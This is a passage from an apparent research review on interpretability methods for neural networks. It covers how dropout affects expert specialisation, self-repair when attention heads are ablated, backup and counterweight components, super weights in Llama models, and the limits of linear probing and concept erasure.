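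An expert's knockout cost, used as a measure of specialisation, is the rise in loss on new text when its output is set to zero in the finished model. Repeating the training data 32 times raised the typical knockout cost by a factor of 1.1 in models with 16 experts per layer and 2.3 in models with 128. Dropout lowered the knockout cost at every level of repetition and weakened the effect of repetition.

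Jha and colleagues suggest that dropout removes the dependence on any single expert and leads the model to represent features in several different ways. There are at least two other explanations:

- **The model has less to lose.** High dropout rates made the models worse when there was little repetition, and a worse model may lose less when an expert disappears. But with heavy repetition dropout made the models better, and the knockout cost was still lower, so this can't be the whole explanation.
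- **Later layers tolerate missing inputs.** Dropout on layer outputs gives later layers practice at working with parts of their input set to zero. They might cope better with a missing expert even if the model stores its knowledge in the same places.

These results may not contradict those of Pochinkov and Schoots, because the two studies measured different kinds of damage. For example, if removing one expert raises the loss by 1.0 on the 1% of tokens that are Python code and has no effect elsewhere, the average loss rises by 0.01. If removing another expert raises the loss by 0.02 on every token, the average rises by 0.02, so the Python specialist appears less important. Similarly, removing AlexNet's bed unit hardly changed overall accuracy but badly hurt accuracy on a few classes. Dropout could reduce the average damage from removing a component and still make components more specific to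 particular skills. To check this, researchers would need to measure the loss increase separately on each kind of text.

An expert also contains many hidden units, so removing a whole expert does not show whether its knowledge is concentrated in a few of them or spread evenly. Jha and colleagues trained some versions with dropout on the experts' hidden units, the position most relevant to selective pruning. These versions handled repeated data better, but the knockout results seem to cover only dropout on layer outputs.

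No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied selective pruning to language models that differ only in dropout. A useful study would train one model without dropout, one with dropout on layer outputs and one with dropout on the hidden feed-forward units, and then prune each to remove its coding ability. It would also need to match the models for general ability, because dropout usually makes a model worse when the training data doesn't repeat.

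### Whether current models use dropout

BERT, GPT-2 and T5 all used a dropout rate of 0.1, according to Liu and colleagues. Developers have moved away from dropout, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a recent example of why. Both types of model in the study, a transformer and an older design called an LSTM, performed considerably better without dropout. A small LSTM's best loss was 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without it.

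The evidence about dropout in particular open-weight models is less direct. Reports on Llama-style models omit the dropout rate, which does not establish that it was zero. Pythia's published configuration is unusual in stating the rate clearly. For a recent model without such a file, the report can support little more than "probably no dropout in pretraining". Liu and colleagues used dropout when fine-tuning BERT for question answering, even for the models they had pretrained without it, because fine-tuning went through the data more than once.

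Dropout could return to pretraining if developers run short of new text. In experiments by Jha and colleagues, small standard transformers could be trained on data repeated about eight times with little harm, while mixture-of-experts models that took similar compute to run began to perform worse at four repetitions. With strong enough dropout or similar methods, the mixture-of-experts models outperformed the standard ones even at more than 64 repetitions. But no method fully made up for the lack of new text, and high dropout rates still hurt performance when there was little repetition, so a developer with enough data has little reason to use high dropout rates.

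## Ablation studies of trained language models and the problem of self-repair

Selective pruning deletes thousands of units at each step. Researchers studying how a language model performs a particular task usually ablate something much smaller, often a single attention head, and measure how much worse the model's prediction becomes. (An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, each moving different information between words.) This measures the head's importance only if the rest of the network behaves as it did before the ablation. In language models, the rest of the network often changes its behaviour, and the researchers who first described this problem in detail suspected that dropout was the cause.

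### Direct and total effects of one head

A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose an attention head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score through the residual stream, but ablating the head lowers the score by only 0.2. The head's direct effect is 0.5, its total effect is 0.2, and self-repair makes up for the other 0.3. This example comes from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024).

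One might expect the total effect to be the larger of the two, since an ablation also deprives later layers of the head's output. If it is smaller, something later in the network has changed in a way that makes up for the loss. A backup could do this by starting to supply the signal itself. So could a counterweight, a component that normally pushes against the head and stops pushing when the head falls silent:

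| | Backup | Counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Later component's contribution in the intact model | 0 | −0.3 |
| Its contribution after the head's ablation | 0.3 | 0 |
| Loss from ablating the head | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Effect of ablating only the later component | None | Score rises by 0.3 |
| Further loss from ablating it after the head | 0.3 | None |

Self-repair is 0.3 in both columns, but only the backup is a second source of the knowledge. A model with a counterweight may have only one copy of the knowledge, and the counterweight partly cancels that copy's influence.

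### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small predicts the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced most of this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Three of these, called "name mover" heads, copy the correct name, Mary, to the output.

Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers together, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This kept the grammatical information but removed any clue to the answer. The gap between the scores of the right and wrong names shrank by only 5%, because other heads had taken over. They called the eight with the largest direct effects "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of these already behaved much like name movers, while the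 others did something different, such as copying both names equally.

Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout caused the self-repair, because it trains a model to cope when parts of it fail. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, but they had no version trained without it for comparison. They also said that more work was needed to find the cause.

The backups they found did not fully explain the model's behaviour either. They removed the same heads from the full model and from their 26-head circuit to see whether the two still behaved alike. The two differed only slightly when the removed heads were random sets or a whole class, such as the name movers. But a greedy search for the most damaging sets found differences of up to 3.09, compared with a normal gap of 3.56 between the two names' scores. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and most had no obvious interpretation.

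### Self-repair in models trained without dropout

*The Hydra Effect* tested a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner plays. The model had been trained without dropout, stochastic depth or LayerDrop. The study ablated one layer at a time by replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts, using 15 of these for each test.

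Ablation triggered two kinds of compensation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the model's highest-scoring token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The balance between the two kinds changed with depth, and by layer 23 of 32 nearly all the compensation came from feed-forward layers lowering the score less.

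This refutes the idea that self-repair requires dropout. The study also claims to disprove the guess by Wang and colleagues, but dropout could still have produced or strengthened the backups in GPT-2 Small. Testing whether dropout adds to self-repair requires two models that differ only in dropout. The study ablated whole layers, so it doesn't show whether the knowledge in a single unit has a copy elsewhere.

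Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads on ordinary text instead of one narrow task. They found self-repair in models of several sizes and families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. For each head, they concentrated on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Some ablations caused almost the full expected loss, while others improved the prediction. One head in a Pythia model often had a large direct effect, but the size of that effect was a poor predictor of how much worse the model performed without the head.

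Since Pythia had no dropout and GPT-2 did, these results confirm that self-repair occurs both with and without dropout, but they don't show which case has more of it. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compares Pythia with OPT, which used dropout, and finds repair in both, but the amount of signal removed differed between the two models. In the mixture-of-experts models of Jha and colleagues, which differed in dropout, the measured damage from knockout was a total effect, so its fall under dropout could mean either more self-repair or a smaller direct effect to begin with. No study appears to have measured self-repair itself in models that differ only in dropout.

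If self-repair doesn't require dropout, it is puzzling that a network should become robust to damage that never happens. *The Hydra Effect* conjectures that training may involve a "natural dropout", in which updates occasionally break a component, so robustness would be useful during training even if it is useless afterwards.

Rushing and Nanda suggest instead that many layers make small corrections to a running prediction. Several heads could then do the same job, and the later ones would normally have little left to correct. This fits their findings in GPT-2 Small, where the backup name movers also move names in ordinary text. The backups also moved names when given the residual stream that the main name movers normally read. On this account, the backups are regularly active heads that happen to be inactive on one task. However, heads that continue repeated sequences don't seem to be repaired,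 which is evidence against this account as a general rule.

### How the lost score comes back

Some self-repair involves no reaction from any head or unit. Before a transformer computes its final scores, a normalisation layer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. An ablated head usually pointed in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller, and the division then enlarges everything that remains. If r is the size before the ablation divided by the size after it, and nothing else reacts, Rushing and Nanda show that

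change in score = (r − 1) × original score + r × change in the head's direct effect.

If the original score is 15 and the stream shrinks by about 2%, so that r = 1.02, removing a direct effect of 0.5 changes the score by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. This is almost exactly the loss in the opening example, and it occurs without a backup or a counterweight, because the model amplifies what remains after the head's information is lost.

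Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. Elsewhere they say it accounts for up to 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. In the opening example, 30% of the direct effect would be 0.15, half of the self-repair, while 30% of the self-repair would be 0.09. They capped the percentages for individual tokens between 0 and 100 because the raw values were so extreme, and they treat the figure as a rough indication.

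Part of the remaining self-repair comes from a small number of feed-forward units. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 units in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Most such units had been lowering the correct token's score and lowered it less after the head was ablated. The units varied from token to token. For one head in a small Pythia model, no unit was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other units changed slightly in both directions, and their effects largely cancelled out. There is therefore no short, fixed list of repair units that a researcher could delete along with the head.

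Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair as a whole is the release of counterweights. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. They gradually shifted the activations of the units most responsible for the answer towards their values for the opposite answer, and measured how later components responded. A backup component that switches on should show no response at first and then a sudden jump. Of 81 later components, 68 changed roughly in proportion to the disturbance, and 52 of those counteracted it. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 30% figure, because replacing a signal with its opposite need not shrink the residual stream.

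A proportional response rules out a sudden switch but not a second source. A head that contributes nothing normally, 0.15 when half the signal is gone and 0.3 when all of it is gone would also respond proportionally, and it would still be a backup as the table defines it. Ablating the later component before and after removing the main one distinguishes a backup from a counterweight, because the effect of ablating it is larger after the removal if it is a backup and smaller if it is a counterweight.

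In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on GPT-2 Small and ranked the other heads by how much their effect grew once the three name movers were removed. This ranking placed a documented backup head above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score taken from the intact model. This suggests that most of the documented backup heads really are backups, even if they respond gradually.

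Counterweights and backups can also compensate for the same ablation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* removed ten information-retrieving heads one by one from a Pythia model. As more heads were removed, the backup heads contributed more, and the heads that suppress copied tokens almost stopped suppressing them. Pythia was trained without dropout, so neither mechanism depends on it.

### Why ablating one component at a time misses redundant causes

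*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this problem, which predates neural networks, with an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so someone who tested the causes by removing one at a time would conclude that neither rock broke it.

The same can be true of two units that feed a later unit whose activation has an upper limit. Suppose the later unit's activation is 0.998 when both are active, 0.88 when one is, and 0.12 when neither is. Removing either unit lowers the activation by about 0.12, but removing both lowers it by about 0.88, nearly four times the sum of the separate losses. The two units therefore behave much like the two full copies in the storage example.

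Backup heads are like the second of two rocks thrown at a bottle. If Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, Billy's has no effect, but it would have broken the bottle if hers had missed. Mueller writes that ordinary ablation would find the first cause and miss the backup. But if the backup were perfect, ablation would miss both, because removing the first cause would change nothing. In practice, ablation detects the main component only because self-repair is usually incomplete.

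Researchers don't know how much they miss by ablating one component at a time. Mueller points out that, as of 2024, nobody had shown a large language model with components that are active at the same time and each sufficient to produce the same output. Components' effects usually add up, so removing any one component changes the output somewhat. But if some kinds of knowledge are more likely to have copies than others, single ablations will be especially likely to miss those kinds.

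### Remedies and their costs

Researchers can ablate components in groups to counter self-repair, but there are too many groups to test them all. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Llama-7B has about 350,000 hidden feed-forward units, which form about 62 billion pairs.

Gong and colleagues avoid most of this computation by starting from a set of components already known to matter. They measure each remaining head's effect twice, with the known set present and with it removed, so GPT-2 Small needs only 284 runs over the test prompts. The method requires knowing the right set in advance. When they started from other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, they found the backups no better than chance. Adding the heads they found to an incomplete account of the name task cut its error from 0.47 to 0.24, so the account was still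 incomplete. The method tests whole heads, and a search over single units would need hundreds of times as many runs.

Iterative ablation can expose a backup after the main component is removed. Selective pruning and the greedy ablation of image classifiers both use some form of it. When a feature has two perfect copies, the search can't reliably find either one, because removing one copy alone has no effect. Each further removal also takes the network further from any state it was in during training.

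Mueller recommends activating components as well as silencing them, to test whether they can produce the behaviour. Like resampling in the storage example, this works even when a unit has copies. It requires about one extra run per component and may also identify units that could cause the behaviour but normally play no part in it.

The effect of an ablation depends on the value that replaces the unit's activation. Suppose a unit has an activation of 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones. The neutral value is 2, so setting the unit to zero takes it past its normal value for false statements. This hurts the model on true statements and may even help it on false ones. If the two activations were 1 and −1, zero would be neutral. Ahmad and colleagues point out that, with all the usual methods, the strength of the disturbance depends on the data rather than on the experimenter. Mean ablation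 is roughly neutral on average, though not for each prompt. When the replacement value comes from another input, the result varies with the input drawn, so it takes many draws to get a stable answer.

Rushing and Nanda give another reason to avoid zero ablation, which is that it changes the size of the residual stream most. Ablating one head in a small Pythia model shrank the stream on 91% of the tokens tested when the head's output was replaced with resampled values, 99% with the mean and 100% with zero. They suggest holding the normalisation factor at its original value during the ablation, which removes that source of self-repair. Gong and colleagues found that this made the backups easier to detect. But with the factor fixed, the result doesn't show how the model would behave if somebody actually deleted the head.

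Researchers can freeze every later component to isolate a head's direct effect, but this misses the head's effects through later layers. Cutting only selected connections is a compromise, but it can also miss backups. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, fully ablating the retrieval heads triggered a backup response, but removing only their direct input to the backup heads did not.

### Cases in which very little is redundant

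Self-repair cannot compensate for every deletion, even of a single weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of Llama-7B's roughly seven billion weights to zero. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and the model could no longer write coherent text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 5.67 to 1,211. When they kept that weight and deleted the 7,000 largest others, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. They found between one and six of these "super weights" in each model they listed.

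A super weight connects one hidden feed-forward unit, usually in an early layer, to one coordinate of the residual stream, where it creates a huge activation that persists through the later layers. Removing the weight sharply raises the probability of common words such as "the". After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9%. Restoring the huge activation alone brought average accuracy back only to about 50%, so the weight must also affect the model in other ways.

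This is an unusual kind of localisation, because almost everything the model does depends on the weight, rather than just one fact or skill that somebody might want to remove. The weight is a hazard for unlearning methods that target units, since deleting the hidden unit also deletes the weight. Yu and colleagues found a super weight in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and accidentally deleting such a weight could explain why selective pruning sometimes destroyed Llama 2's general ability within two steps.

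In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) confirmed the collapse in five models by deleting the weights at the published locations. The apparent damage depended on the measure. In one model, perplexity rose from 9.6 to about 42,000, while accuracy on a four-choice science test fell only from 73% to 60.5%. In five further models they deleted the two largest weights instead, which had no effect. This shows that size is a poor guide to finding super weights, though those models may still have some.

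Mixture-of-experts models may be less vulnerable to the loss of single weights. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) looked for critical weights in several such models and found them only in Qwen3-MoE. Wesel suggests that training rules which share work among the experts also spread out influence, but did not test this. However, *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that many of these models depend heavily on a very small number of experts.

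A more relevant result for finding knowledge comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which examines how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, as in "The athlete that the managers like" followed by "does" or "do". About 200 hidden feed-forward units, out of roughly 459,000, were enough for nearly normal performance when all the others were fixed at their averages. Fixing only those 200 almost eliminated the preference for the correct verb, so any dormant backups elsewhere in the feed-forward layers were not enough to restore performance. The 200 could still include redundant copies that are normally active, because the method selects and removes such copies together.

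Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many units when they used the outputs of the feed-forward layers instead of the hidden units. In those outputs, as in the residual stream, little causes features to align with single coordinates.

Single units could also have large effects. Arora and colleagues asked 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and scaled the activation of one unit by factors between 0 and 2. On most questions, this was enough to change the model's top answer from the capital to the state. In the true-or-false task of Ahmad and colleagues, one or two units accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict in each of the four models, even though later components partly offset their effect.

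These tasks are narrow, with short answers and similar sentences, and units that control the answer to one kind of question may also be used for many others. Still, results on them show that the same model can self-repair and also depend strongly on a few units. A small effect from a single ablation is therefore weak evidence that a unit is unimportant, but a large and specific effect is good evidence that the model relies on it for that task.

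## What probing studies show about spread-out information

Ablating one unit can have little effect because the information is spread over many units, or because later components compensate for the loss. A linear probe can detect spread-out information because it can read every unit in a layer at once, and it doesn't trigger compensation because it leaves the network unchanged. But a probe can also detect information that the network never uses.

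### How a probe adds up weak signals

To train a probe, researchers run labelled inputs through a trained network, record one layer's activations and adjust the probe's weights to predict the labels as well as possible. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) notes that this training problem is convex, so the probe cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum. Researchers then test the probe on new inputs, because a probe with more weights than training examples can fit almost any labels.

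Suppose half of the inputs contain a feature, and its presence raises a unit's average activation by 0.3 standard deviations of the unit's noise. If the noise is normally distributed, a probe on this unit that uses the best threshold, halfway between the two averages, is right 56% of the time. With 200 test inputs, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so a researcher who tested only this unit could easily miss the feature.

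If 100 such units have independent noise, adding their activations multiplies the gap between the averages by 100 but the noise only by 10. The separation rises from 0.3 to 3 standard deviations, and accuracy rises to 93%, the same as for one unit with a separation of 3. In general, n units with separation d give an accuracy of Φ(d√n/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z.

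| Units read | Separation with independent noise | Accuracy with independent noise | Accuracy if the noise of any two units has a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 56% | 56% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 68% | 63% |
| 100 | 3 | 93% | 68% |
| 400 | 6 | 99.9% | 68% |

Fixing one of the 100 independent units at its average value lowers the probe's accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, and fixing half of them still leaves accuracy at 86%. Testing units one at a time therefore misses a signal that the probe detects easily.

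The last column shows that extra units improve a probe's accuracy much less when they share noise. With 100 exact copies of one unit, including its noise, accuracy stays at 56% because the copies add no information. Rising accuracy is therefore a sign that units carry separate evidence, but this test can't detect exact copies.

### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe with enough capacity can learn a task that the network never learned. Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed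 only by recognising words and memorising their labels. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes have similar accuracy on the real task, but the large nonlinear one could have reached its score mostly by memorising. Even the linear probe memorised a great deal. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang also applied dropout to the probe rather than the language model, but this did not reliably make nonlinear probes more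 selective.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label. Memorisation is therefore the best way to solve the control task but not the real one. A control is more useful if it targets a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To rule this out, the study shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis beat these controls.

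An untrained network provides another baseline for probe accuracy. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) trained probes to distinguish pairs of contrasting inputs for 164 concepts. On the residual stream of an untrained language model, the median accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. A random network passes on some information about its input, and a probe can find that information even though the network hasn't learned to use it.

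After training, the median was above 99% at every reported checkpoint, and about nine in ten concepts reached at least 99%. Probes on whole layers would therefore probably show little difference between language models trained with and without dropout, even if the models stored features very differently.

### Information that a network holds but does not use

A layer may carry an unused feature simply because it comes along with other information about the input. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested whether the units that probes rank highly are the ones that matter when someone changes them. They studied grammatical features such as tense and gender in a multilingual version of BERT, where each layer represents a word by 768 numbers. They compared three rankings of these units:

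- the size of each unit's weight in a linear probe;
- the order in which a second kind of probe, based on normal distributions, selects units to improve its accuracy;
- the difference between a unit's average activations for the feature's different values, such as past and present, which requires no probe.

One study found that a good probe can perform well even when the units it uses are poorly ranked. In more than half of the 156 combinations of language, feature and layer, one type of probe did better with randomly chosen or even bottom-ranked units than the other type did with its top-ranked ones. Researchers therefore have to use the same probe for all the rankings they compare.

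They then changed the units inside the model. In most cases, they could set about 400 of the 768 units in layer 2 to zero without changing the model's predictions. Shifting the units towards their averages for the opposite value had a much larger effect. For Spanish gender in layer 2, zeroing the 50 top-ranked units caused errors on 1% of words, while shifting the same 50 caused errors on 49%. On 37% of words, shifting had the intended effect of making the model predict the right word in the wrong gender.

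Ranking units by averages usually worked best for making these changes, although it usually did worse than the other two rankings in the probing tests. For Spanish number in layer 12, shifting 80 units chosen by averages changed the number and nothing else on 40% of words. The figure was 23% with 150 units chosen by the linear probe's ranking, and 16% with 140 units chosen by the other probe's ranking.

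One reason probe weights can disagree with a ranking of units by average activation is that a probe can use one unit to remove noise from another. Suppose unit A carries a feature plus noise, and unit B carries only the same noise. The best probe subtracts B from A, so B gets as large a weight as A although it carries no information about the feature. Ranking units by how much their average activation changes with the feature would put B last. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that, in theory, the direction in which a network writes a feature can be almost at right angles to the direction that best reads it.

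There are two reasons for caution about the size of the effects. Antverg and Belinkov moved the top-ranked unit by eight times the difference between the averages, so the measured effects may be larger than the units' normal effects. The 768 numbers are also coordinates of the residual stream, where there is little reason to expect features to line up with single units.

### Probes limited to a few units

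Sparse probes, which can use only a limited number of units (k), can show how concentrated a feature is. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained them on the hidden feed-forward units of seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They probed for more than 100 features and lowered k from 256 to 1 to see whether one unit was enough for a feature or whether accuracy kept rising with more units.

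Both patterns appeared. In early layers, many units responded to the phrase "social security", but each also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding up the activations of three of these units separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the data. In middle layers, single units seemed to respond only to French text or only to code in the language Go. Pythia was trained without dropout, so specialised units like these can form without it. Larger models used fewer units per feature on average, though not for every kind of feature. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), an earlier study of several language models, also found that the number of units varied by feature, with verbs depending on many and interjections on few.

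Accuracy can rise with k even when the units do not share one feature. For example, a model might have no "athlete" unit but one unit for each sport, and a probe could detect athletes by combining them. Gurnee and colleagues suggest checking whether the units are active together. Only one of the sport units should respond to any one athlete, whereas all the units of a distributed code should respond. This check fails for features that require several others at once, such as "living female footballer", because separate units for "living", "female" and "footballer" would all be active.

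High accuracy at k = 1 can be misleading too, because it depends on the examples chosen for comparison. One unit detected the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly when the other examples were random text. But titles accounted for less than half of its activity, and most of the rest came from section headings.

Gurnee and colleagues also ablated some of the units they found. Probing had found a unit that cleanly identified French text in both the smallest and the largest model. Zeroing that unit raised the prediction error on French text by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest. The largest model therefore depended on its unit far less. It had over 40 times as many hidden units, so it may have had others for French, or later layers may have compensated.

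Researchers sometimes test a small set of units both by training a fresh probe on those units alone and by keeping the whole-layer probe while fixing all the other units at their averages. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) reports that the fresh probe was better by at most 1.2 percentage points for some kinds of AI-written text and by 3.6 to 4.7 for others, and interprets the larger gaps as a sign of a more distributed code. But in the example of 100 independent units, both methods give the same accuracy for any subset, however widely the signal is spread. A gap may instead mean that the whole-layer probe uses some units to cancel the noise in others.

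### How similar units are to one another

A sparse probe uses the smallest set of units that works, so it tends to leave out units that duplicate information already in the set. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, looked for duplicates more directly in BERT and XLNet, two language models of similar size. They grouped units whose activations rose and fell together, kept one random unit from each group, and trained classifiers for 11 language tasks on the remaining units. They could discard 85% of BERT's 9,984 units and 92% of XLNet's without losing accuracy.

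These figures do not mean that 85% of the units were copies, because the setting Dalvi and colleagues used let units share a group with an average correlation of only about 0.3. At that correlation, one unit predicts about 9% of the variation in another. The classifiers may not have needed most of what was discarded. When the researchers used a much stricter setting, about 95% of the groups lay within one layer or two adjacent ones. Some of this similarity probably arises because the residual stream carries the same numbers from one layer to the next, and such repeats are not independent backups.

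They also searched for the smallest set of units that kept at least 97% of the accuracy on each task. In BERT, this ranged from 10 units for recognising whether two questions mean the same thing to 750 for dividing sentences into phrases. They counted the remaining units as redundant for that task, including those irrelevant to it. They removed no units from the running model, so the results describe what a classifier needs rather than what BERT itself needs.

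### Why erasing directions does not count copies

Another approach is to erase what a probe found and test whether a new probe can still succeed. In *Null It Out* (2020), Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict a property, removed the direction it used from the data, and repeated the process with a new classifier each time. They applied this to gender in word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. They concluded that gender occupied dozens to hundreds of directions.

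The number of rounds is not necessarily the number of copies. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, subtracted the average word vector for one gender from the average for the other and removed the resulting direction. This single step achieved the same result as 10 to 15 rounds of the repeated method.

*LEACE* (2023) explains why this works. It proves that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess, on any convex measure of error, if and only if every class has the same average activations. With two classes, there is only one difference between averages to remove, so the *LEACE* method removes at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes.

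This is true however many units carry the signal. In the 100-unit example, the averages differ by 0.3 in every unit, so the difference between them is a single direction across all 100. Two full copies of a bed detector also form one direction, the sum of the two units. Once that direction is removed, only the difference between the copies remains, which is noise. The repeated method needs more rounds because each classifier finds a direction slightly different from the one between the averages. The number of rounds therefore depends on the classifier and is only weak evidence of how the network stores the feature.

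Removing *units* is a better way to count copies. A researcher can find the best one-unit probe, exclude that unit, retrain on the rest, and repeat, counting how many times a single unit is enough. Gurnee and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated pruning. The count can still be too high if some units respond to a related feature that occurs in the same examples.

Erasure is more useful for testing whether a network uses a feature. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) erased properties such as part of speech from BERT's activations and measured how much worse its word predictions became. This test is informative only if the erasure removes little else. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that, in two of three cases, removing random directions hurt the model more than erasing the property with Ravfogel and colleagues' iterative method, so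 the damage could not be attributed to the erased property. Mean projection and LEACE, which erase a property in a single step, passed this check.

Linear erasure may also leave information that a network can recover. After the 35 rounds of erasure on word vectors, a small nonlinear classifier still identified gender with 85% accuracy. The layers after an erased one are also nonlinear, and they may receive the feature from other positions in the text. *LEACE* therefore describes a version that erases the feature at every layer.

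### Combining a probe with an ablation

Probing and ablation miss different things, so together they can distinguish the ways of storing a feature. The table shows the results of both for the bed detector from the storage example, with half of the photographs containing a bed and noise of 0.1 in each unit. The last row adds a unit that responds to beds but that the network ignores, because the network detects beds in another way.

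| Storage | Probe on the best single unit | Fresh probe on the rest of the layer | After ablating that unit | After activating it in a photograph without a bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) One unit | Almost 100% | 50% | Misses beds | Reports a bed |
| (b) Ten weak units | 69% | 93% | Detects beds | Reports no bed |
| (c) Two full copies | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Detects beds | Reports a bed |
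| (d) One unit and a dormant backup | Almost 100% | 50% | Detects beds | Reports a bed |
| Unused unit | Almost 100% | Varies | Detects beds | Reports no bed |

Ablation alone separates only (a) from the other cases. The one-unit probe then identifies (b), and the fresh probe separates (c) from (d). Without the final test, an unused unit can look exactly like the main unit in (d). To find the backup in (d), the researcher can ablate the main unit and train new probes on later layers, where the backup is now active.

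Real results are less clear-cut, since self-repair is usually partial and one unit may serve several features. The French unit in the largest Pythia model passed the one-unit probe, but ablating it had little effect, which rules out a pure case of (a). Training a new probe on the other units and trying to activate the French unit in English text would narrow down the explanation.

### Whether dropout changes what probes find

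No published study appears to have varied dropout in training and then measured the accuracy of sparse probes. In the closest test, *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025) treated each unit in a small MNIST classifier as either on or off and searched for the sets of units whose joint state most influenced the output. At higher dropout rates, these sets were smaller and more of the other units duplicated them.

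This supports the idea that dropout produces several copies of a compact code. But the method measures how units interact, not how widely a signal is spread. If ten units each add a tenth of the signal, their effects add up, and the method would describe them as ten sets of one unit each. Smaller sets could therefore mean either that units are more specialised or that their effects are more purely additive.

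Two other studies found more redundancy with dropout. *Exploring higher-order neural network node interactions with total correlation* (2024) trained pairs of MNIST networks from the same starting weights, one with 50% dropout and one without, and found that units in later layers shared much more information in the networks with dropout. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), 40% dropout made the units of VGG image classifiers clearer in meaning and more redundant, but had little effect on ResNets. These are high dropout rates, and all three studies used image classifiers.

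*Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (Lässig, December 2025) reports a much larger effect, but not from ordinary probes. Lässig investigated whether a network's internal structure alone determines what its parts represent, a question from theories of consciousness. Lässig trained 1,000 small MNIST networks with 20% dropout and 1,000 without, then tried to identify their units from the weights alone.

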